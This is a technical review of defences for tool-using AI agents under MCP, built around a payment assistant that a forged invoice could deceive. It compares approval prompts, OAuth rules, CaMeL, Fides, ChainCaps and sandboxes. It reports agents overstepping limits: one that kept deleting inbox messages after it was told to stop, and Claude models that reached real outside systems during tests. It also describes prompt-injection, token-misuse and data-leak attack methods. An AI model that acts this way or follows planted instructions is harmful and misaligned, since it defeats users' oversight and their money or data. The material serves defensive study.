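Before the invoice assistant pays Northgate, it might show the prompt "Pay £480.00 to Northgate Printing, account GB29NWBK60161331926819, reference 2291?" The user probably remembers the supplier and the rough amount, but few people know a supplier's account number. If a forged email changes only the account number, the prompt will look right. The host could help by adding that the user has never paid this account before.

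Approval prompts from coding agents can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

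The runtime has to enforce the approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A runtime that holds each deletion until the user clicks guarantees the wait, but not that the user reads the prompt before clicking.

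The Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommends approval for tool calls but is stricter about installing servers on the user's computer. If a client offers one-click installation, MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires the client to show the exact command in full and get the user's explicit consent.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and in August it reported a rate of 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and about 48% of those who work from the command line have written rules that in effect let the agent run any code without asking.

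Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. It then gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate model that reviews an agent's actions. The results were:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
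| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a later study of software developers, proposes a similar decline, but only as a hypothesis.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. Still, the gap is large enough that more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

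Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These figures don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results. Text planted in an email therefore can't reach it directly, but it also can't trace where an account number came from. For the invoice assistant, it would receive a request to pay Northgate and a call that appears to do so, even if the account belonged to a thief.

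In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The case for asking

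The main argument for approval prompts is that only the user knows what they wanted. An attentive user can stop an unwanted payment whether it results from an attack, a misunderstanding or a bug.

Yan found that prompts can work reasonably well for everyday tasks. In the study, 113 people without a software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had a model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

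The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions one at a time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, 133 went through because a participant approved them.

At four rules per participant, the 140 rules imply 35 participants and 245 overreaching actions. Their rules let about 60% of those actions through. On the same basis, the people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60%.

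That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions were easier. Participants saw at most 18 prompts, which were about everyday actions instead of shell commands. More than a third of the actions overreached, which gave people a reason to stay alert. An assistant that pays genuine invoices for months before a forged one arrives would give its user much less reason to look closely.

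Together, the two studies suggest saving approval prompts for a small number of consequential actions that users can understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly suggests that low-risk actions should proceed automatically, risky ones should need approval, and some should never be allowed. The invoice assistant could search email freely, ask before each payment, and have no way to edit the list of approved payees. The host should also tie each approval to the exact arguments it showed the user, so that the agent can't change the account after the user approves.

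### Four hints about a tool

To decide when to ask, a host needs to know what each tool does. MCP lets a server describe this in annotations, which include four true-or-false hints. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists their defaults and how a client might use them:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible response when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval |
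| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, not just additions | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat its output as possibly untrusted |

A false hint can cause the harm the host is meant to prevent. If a server labels a tool that deletes files as read-only, a host that relies on the label will run it without asking for approval. If the bank wrongly labels `send_payment` as idempotent, the host may retry after a lost reply and pay Northgate twice.

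When MCP's maintainers first discussed annotations, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling the annotations hints, requiring clients to distrust them by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

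The defaults support Hosmer's position on the four hints. Each default is already the worst case, so any hint that changes one makes the tool look safer. A host that applies the defaults strictly therefore gains no security from an untrusted server's hints. But many servers provide no annotations, and some clients don't apply the defaults strictly. For those clients, even an untrusted server's warning that its tool is destructive could be useful, since a false warning causes only an unnecessary prompt.

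The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which software enforces. They argue that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, developers should put it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By that test, `readOnlyHint` works as a hint only when the host already trusts the server. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

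In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. Two were drafts, one covering trust and sensitivity labels and the other a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at the earlier proposal stage. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity draft after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. Such labels could help a host detect when a session combines the three parts of the lethal trifecta. The list of changes in the July 2026 revision includes no new tool annotations.

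A host can also classify tools itself. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server and uses a model to label each tool from its name, description and schema. On 100 tools not used for tuning, the main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90%, and the full set of action labels matched exactly for 69%. But the server still supplies the text that the model classifies, and the evaluation didn't include servers that supplied deliberately misleading text.

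### What an access token proves

For access over the web, MCP uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional, and servers on the user's own computer get their credentials another way. In the invoice example, the process would be:

1. The client calls the bank's MCP server without a token. The server refuses the call and identifies the bank's login service and the permission it needs.
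2. The client records which login service it expects an answer from, then opens it in the user's browser. It includes the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user logs in and agrees to let the assistant make payments.
4. The login service sends the client a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the bank's MCP server checks it each time.

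The token could represent this information:

| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's login service | Who granted the access |
| Subject | Customer 4821 | Whose account the client may use |
| Audience | The bank's MCP server | Where the token is valid |
| Scope | `payments:send` | What the client may do |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. today | When the access ends |

A scope is a named permission. If the client has only `payments:read`, the server should reject a payment request and return the name of the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to grant it, which MCP calls step-up authorisation. The assistant therefore doesn't need permission to pay until the user first asks it to make a payment.

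None of these fields identifies the invoice. The assistant would use the same token, with the same audience and scope, to send £480 to a thief as it would to pay Northgate. The bank can verify from the token that the user authorised the assistant to make payments, but not that the user wanted this one. The bank could limit the loss by defining a narrower scope, such as one that covers only payments under £500 to approved payees.

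### How the rules changed

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace MCP's authentication rules up to November 2025. The table adds the July 2026 changes:

| Revision | Main change | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication | None |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with a secret tied to each login | Someone intercepts the one-time code |
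| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | A malicious server obtains a token that works elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Scopes requested as needed | A stolen token carries more permissions than the task required |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a login response | A malicious login service obtains another service's code |

Since March 2025, the client has had to create a random secret before each login and at first send only a hash of it. To redeem the authorisation code, the client must present the secret itself, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

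**Misused tokens.** A malicious currency converter could name the bank's login service as its own. The client might then get a token there and hand it to the converter, which could use it at the bank. To prevent this, the client now has to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token. The login service can then issue a token valid only for the converter, and the bank's MCP server must reject it. This works only if the login service supports the feature, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges. MCP also forbids servers from passing on clients' tokens to other services.

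**Mixed-up logins.** An attacker might instead run the converter's login service and redirect the user's browser to the bank's genuine login page. The user logs in, and the bank returns a code. The client is still completing a login with the converter's service, so it sends the code and its own secret to the attacker. Under the July 2026 rules, the client compares the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded before login. Here the response names the bank, so the client must reject it.

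This check has a gap because the specification recommends, but does not require, that login services name themselves in the response. If the bank's service doesn't, the client in this example may go ahead. Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that not every login service sends this information yet, and that a later revision may require it. Tabata (2026) describes the July changes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as established OAuth practice made explicit for MCP.

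An MCP server that connects many clients to another company's service may use a single identity for all of them. If that company's login page remembers the user's earlier consent, an attacker can register a new client and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the page skips the consent screen and the attacker gains the user's access. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each client and to show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the authorisation code.

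### How many servers require a login?

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find MCP servers, then contacted each one to confirm that it was live. They found 7,973:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one that a company had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 records that included customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

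Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic registration, which lets clients sign up automatically, affected 96.6% of the servers. These rates may not hold for all OAuth servers, because the researchers could test only those that offered dynamic registration and let outsiders log in. MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, although clients may still use it with older login services.

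*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This share isn't comparable with the 40.55%, because servers that use a fixed token or key also lack OAuth. The study also found 687 tools, across 640 servers, that appeared to let anyone who could reach them run commands without logging in.

### Would certifying servers help?

OAuth lets a server check a client's permissions, but the client can't use it to check whether the server is honest. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) raises three objections to MCP's design: servers declare their own capabilities without proof, they can use sampling to send the model text labelled as the user's, and output from one server can influence calls to another.

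Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, would require each server to present a certificate from a recognised authority listing its capabilities. It would also authenticate every message, mark which server a sampling request came from, and ask the user before data moved between servers. They tested it on 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all 2024 models. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

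| Attack | Tools without MCP | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| One server influencing another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Sampling | – | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the certificates contributed. A certificate could confirm that the currency converter comes from a named company and offers tools, but not that its descriptions are harmless. It also wouldn't help against a forged email delivered by a genuine mail server. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to attacks that, like this email, arrive in content the agent retrieved legitimately.

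The 8.7% success rate reported for attacks between servers under AttestMCP is hard to interpret. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data crosses between servers, but a separate test of that setting gave an attack success rate of 31.7%. The 8.7% matches the result for blocking such transfers altogether, which reduced task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. The results also depend on the assumption that users read the prompts carefully, which Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test attacks aimed at AttestMCP itself.

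The objection to sampling matters much less now that the maintainers have deprecated the feature, as they did in July 2026, but hosts that still support it need to show where a request came from. Prompt templates still have a related problem, because the bank's `/pay_invoice` command labels the bank's text as the user's.

The other two objections still apply. Servers describe their own tools without proof, and the model reads text from all of them in one context. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. Software that blocks the transfer is more reliable, but it would also stop the invoice assistant from copying an account number from an email into a payment.

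### Official advice on deployment

The NSA's May 2026 guidance warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data after approval without the user having to consent again. It recommends giving each server only the access it needs, running its tools in a sandbox, and sending outgoing traffic through a filter. For instance, a company could run the invoice assistant's mail server on its own machines and let it connect only to the email provider.

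The guidance also advises developers to sign sensitive messages and include an expiry time and protection against replay. A signature would let the bank detect a change to a payment request on its way from the client, but it wouldn't prevent a payment to a thief if the client had signed that request. The guidance objected that MCP didn't require developers to manage the expiry, renewal and cancellation of access tokens. The current rules require login services to replace renewal tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, but they still only recommend short-lived access tokens.

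The NSA recommends scanning networks for MCP servers that need no login. It also recommends logging every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. If a payment were disputed, such a log would show which account number the assistant submitted and whose access it used. To establish whether the user agreed to that account, the host would also need to record what its approval prompt displayed.

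## Which protections hold when the model is deceived?

A log can show afterwards that a forged email tricked the assistant into sending money, but it can't recover the money. Developers can make such deception rarer by training the model to resist planted instructions, or by filtering the text it reads. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that attackers have defeated many of these defences by adapting their text to them. Developers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be deceived, and use other software to limit what it can do when that happens.

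### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on an arrangement of two models that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. For the Northgate invoice, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
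2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable whose contents the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs facts from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which fills in a fixed set of fields.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
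5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The program might be:

```python
found = search_email("Northgate Printing invoice")
text = read_email(found[0].id)
bill = ask_reader("Find the account, amount, currency and number", text, Bill)
send_payment("Northgate Printing", bill.account, bill.amount,
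             bill.currency, bill.reference)
```

An instruction in the email to make a second payment has no effect, because the program contains only one payment. The reading model may follow the email's instructions, but it can only put wrong values into `bill`. One of those values could be a thief's account number, and without step 5 the £480 would go there.

A policy that refuses any account number from an email would stop the thief, and the program could still pay Northgate using the number on the user's approved list. But the amount would still come from the email, so a forged invoice could make the assistant overpay Northgate. A sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids transfers if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source, so the user would have to supply the £480 figure as well.

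CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time while the program is running, so they aren't suited to rules about a whole task, such as requiring the assistant to eventually tell Northgate about any payment it makes. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a model checker searches every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the planning model receives a description of it and can repair the program before it makes any payment.

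### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch.

The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and it covers only one agent. When one agent instructs another, text that the first handled as data can reach the second as a command, so a group of individually protected agents may still be open to attack.

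Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with planted attacks. They ran 16 tasks three times each without an attack, and then with nine attacks. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that failed |
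|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

With the policies off, five attacks succeeded in 622 runs. Turning the policies on stopped all the attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide (about 27 points either way for the 37.5% figure), but Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

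The policies are worth having even though fixing the plan in advance was enough in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack. In those 97, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing values, such as an account number, instead of adding tool calls.

Two of the five successful attacks got around a fixed plan in another way. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker could therefore do almost anything without making the program depart from its plan.

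Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks its labels. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL then treated the value as trusted. If the program built the payment details that way, the thief's account number could pass a policy meant to stop it. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete. Randori, the agent Garby and colleagues built, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs and lets the planning model declare in advance which untrusted values the program may use. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the same banking tasks, and across three models attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

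An agent can also get this kind of protection without separating planning from execution. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which a single ReAct-style agent writes code in a typed programming language, and the compiler rejects code that would send protected data somewhere forbidden. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. In the only attack counted as successful, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review recommending another.

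### Fides labels what the model has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system. Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, then blocks actions that the labels forbid. CaMeL uses it too, but Fides keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after the previous one has finished.

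Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. If z is made from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If the user and their accountant may read one document, and the user and Northgate may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

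A model's output gets the combined label of its whole context, because software can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output. Once the invoice assistant has read Northgate's email, every call it writes is untrusted, and a policy that allows payments only from a trusted context blocks all its payments for the rest of the task.

Fides gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model:

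1. `read_email` returns the message, and Fides stores its untrusted body under a name such as `#read_email_0.body`. The model reads only the name.
2. The model asks a second, isolated model to find the amount in that variable. The answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The model calls `send_payment` with Northgate's account number from the approved list and the new variable as the amount.
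4. Fides fills in the value and checks the labels. The policy might require a trusted source for the decision to pay and for the account number, but accept an untrusted amount.

The model can open a variable when its next step depends on the contents, but its context then becomes untrusted. It can also query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer. A policy may let the model act on that answer, since an attacker can convey very little information through a single yes or no.

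Fides guarantees that a tool call runs only if it satisfies the policy. It also prevents secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. But it doesn't prevent someone from inferring a secret from the agent's behavior. If the assistant emails Northgate only when the account holds more than £5,000, Northgate learns something about the balance by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out too many useful tasks.

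They tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic agent without policies carried out 152 planted attacks, not counting cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. Fides without policies carried out 21. With policies, neither agent carried out any, so the security comes from the policies. Hiding the text serves to recover some of the usefulness they take away, as the percentages of completed tasks show:

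| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | Fides, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Fides did worse on travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the text only made the tasks harder. GPT-4o often confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, which suggests that part of the performance loss will shrink as models improve.

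Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that these comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because a careful developer would make that agent ask the user before every consequential call. They therefore measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3% and Fides 50.1%. Their new agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%, because it tells the model what the policies are and lets it plan accordingly.

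Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which it then treats as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each job. The experiments assume that users would approve harmless requests and stop harmful ones. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. A mistaken endorsement can also do more damage than a single mistaken approval, because a user who endorses a forged invoice has approved whatever the assistant does because of it.

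### Eight rules for running a call

CaMeL and Fides both change how the model works. A host can instead leave the model alone and check each call when it arrives. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, sets out eight invariants, which are conditions that must hold every time a call runs. In plain words, with the invoice assistant as the example, they are:

| Invariant | Example |
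|---|---|
| A description can't grant permission | A converter's claim that it may make payments changes nothing |
| Approval can't replace permission | A click on "yes" doesn't authorise a payment the assistant has no right to make |
| The check applies to the resource the tool will really use | A call can't name one account for the check and pay another |
| Permission belongs to a particular caller | Another customer's assistant can't use it |
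| Permission covers a particular tool, resource and period | Access to the calendar doesn't extend to the bank, and it ends when the user withdraws it |
| A managed transfer must suit both source and destination | A private file can't go to a tool that isn't cleared for personal data |
| Every refusal leaves a record of that attempt | An earlier log entry doesn't count |
| Protocol data and approvals must fit the current request | Nobody can use one approval for two payments |

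Liu built these checks twice, without sharing code. The first version, HCP, is a single runtime that keeps track of permissions, stored data and tasks. The second divides the work between a gateway and the service behind it. A script then attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows, with these results:

| Setup | Violations that succeeded | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
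| Scans, ownership checks and prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with every prompt declined | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 | 25 |

Liu designed the violations around the same eight rules, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The scores still show that the rules can be enforced in quite different software, and that refusing every risky request is a poor substitute for enforcing them. Removing single checks from HCP showed which ones prevented the most violations. Without the check for a matching permission, six more violations succeeded.

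There were fewer attacks to stop in tests with live models. On 24 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol never tried to do what the attacker wanted, with or without the checks. Without the checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved four of the attackers' goals, including a money transfer. When it tried similar actions under the two controllers, they blocked all ten of its harmful calls. None of the three other models in a follow-up test attempted an attacker's goal.

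The checks interfered with ordinary work. In the follow-up without attacks, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks with no checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway, and 59 of 67 with HCP. These figures probably understate how much the checks would interfere in practice, since Liu took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. A real host would have to work out which payment to permit from a request such as "please pay the invoice".

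HCP and the gateway add too little delay to be much of an obstacle. In two sets of measurements, HCP added 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds to a file copy that otherwise took 2.28 milliseconds, and the gateway added 0.10 and 0.03 milliseconds. By comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds to answer a single request.

### Secrets in ordinary arguments

The transfer rule has a large gap because it applies only when the agent moves data through a special channel that keeps the label. If the model reads a secret and types it into an ordinary argument, the label is lost, and the call is allowed as long as its destination is permitted. The leak described earlier, in which private email is hidden in the `reference` field of a genuine payment, would pass every permission check.

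Liu confirmed this with real MCP servers. Both controllers let the secret through to a permitted file and a permitted web address. Two remedies stopped the leak, but each had a drawback. Blocking messages to the outside after the agent had read anything sensitive also blocked an unrelated note. Giving the model a sealed handle in place of the sensitive text let the note through, but did nothing when the model already knew the secret from elsewhere.

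Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, build a whole system around such handles. Their example is an agent that reads an invoice and forwards it to an approver:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the model a reference, `INV_42`, with a short summary of the supplier, amount and due date.
2. The model proposes sending `INV_42` to the approver's address.
3. A policy engine checks the complete request and ties its approval to that exact recipient and document.
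4. A separate program, the only one that can send email, confirms that the request hasn't changed and that nobody has used the approval before. It then fetches the invoice and sends it.

With GPT-4o mini, this reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. That loss is small compared with CaMeL's or Fides's, though the three systems ran with different models and policies. The design deliberately gives up some security so that the model can use the summaries to plan. Anything in a summary can still leak, and a summary of a forged invoice will repeat its false information.

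### When permitted calls combine

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem of harmless-looking calls that add up to a harmful result. For example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, downloads industry figures, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. It had permission for each step, but salary data has left the company. The paper calls this permission laundering.

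ChainCaps gives every value a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool t produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's results may ever be allowed. Because the formula only intersects sets, a value can lose destinations as it moves from tool to tool but can't gain any. Suppose that text from email may go only to the user's screen, and that the list of approved payees may go to the screen or the bank. A summary of both may go only to the screen, so ChainCaps blocks a payment whose reference contains it.

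The same rule would block the reference "2291", which also came from an email. The developer could allow email text to go to the bank, which reopens the leak, or issue a single-use token that releases this one value. ChainCaps supports these tokens, but someone has to decide when to issue them.

Jiang and colleagues put ChainCaps in a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers and tested it with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded 25–68% of the time without it and 0–4.8% with it. The agents still finished 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. The proxy can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so it applies the tightest budget attached to anything in the context. On a harder set of ordinary tasks, this caused wrong refusals in 45% of cases, or 20% when the budget was reset between tasks. Liu likewise found that ChainCaps blocked the agent from sending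 an unrelated note after it had read a secret.

The results also depend on the manifests, the files that record what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and all the ordinary tasks succeeded. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and half of the ordinary tasks succeeded. Similarly, in Liu's tests, every system released a secret that had a missing or incorrect label.

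### Sandboxes and network limits

The attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps mostly involved scripts and shell commands. The proxy handles the call that starts a script, but not what the script does afterwards. A sandbox limits file and network access through the operating system, so its limits apply however the program was written.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends running an agent's code in a container, a common type of sandbox, and matching the degree of isolation to the task. The program that adds up Northgate's invoices needs copies of the emails but no network access. Limiting the mail server's network access to the email provider gives less protection than it seems to, because a program that can reach the provider may be able to email the files to a thief. Developers of autonomous agents often rely on sandboxes where others would use approval prompts, according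 to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

A sandbox protects only as well as it is configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

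The models acted on a false description of their surroundings, and the barrier that should have made the mistake harmless was missing. No attacker had planted any text, so these weren't prompt injections. An earlier post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes the first three cases, and a separate one from British government testing, partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better-behaved models might have left the real systems alone, but a working network block would have protected those systems regardless of how the models behaved.

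The fault was also hard to notice. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Testing the isolation beforehand takes far less work. In Liu's experiments with real MCP servers, the software tried to reach the outside network 151 times, and every attempt failed.

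### Where enforcement runs out

An agent can carry out some requests only by letting untrusted text decide what it does, such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" or "pay the bill in this file." Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks and found that the agent's next step depended on tool output in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks, and 44% of the banking tasks.

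Both successful attacks on Randori came from such a task. The user asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. The planning model had declared in advance that the program could use the file's contents. The attack failed without that permission, but the genuine payment would have failed too. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from what their system tries to prevent. That seems right, because a genuine bill and a forged one would carry identical labels.

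A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing loops and branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses this approach to adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, with another model reporting what is on the screen. If no branch leads to success, the task fails. Limiting the isolated model to yes-or-no answers also helps, but one wrong answer can still cause harm. If the assistant pays whenever that model answers "yes" to "Is this invoice genuine?", a forged email only has to produce a "yes" to trigger a payment.

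**Malicious servers.** CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia treat tool descriptions as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning from their scope. A poisoned description would reach the planning model before it wrote its program, so the attacker's step could be part of the plan from the start. ChainCaps and Liu's controllers rely on what someone has recorded about each tool, but a server can behave differently from its record. A mail server, for example, has to read the user's email. If its operator sends a copy of every message to a thief, the host can't detect this because the copying happens on the operator's machine. The host can only limit the damage by giving the server fewer messages to read, or by running it in a sandbox under the user's control.

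A model can cause harm without taking any forbidden action. A forged invoice in Northgate's name might ask for £980 instead of £480. The payment will go through if the account is on the approved list, the amount is under the £1,000 limit and the policy accepts amounts from email. An email can also contain text that makes the isolated model leave it out of a summary, so the user never hears about the message. Even without an attacker, the model can misread a request and make a permitted payment that nobody wanted.

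The limits do cap the loss. Suppose the assistant can pay only approved suppliers, at most £1,000 at a time and £2,000 a day, and has no other way to move the money. If a forged email completely deceives the model, the user could lose up to £2,000 a day in payments to real suppliers, who may be willing to refund the money. The forger would receive money only if they were one of those suppliers.

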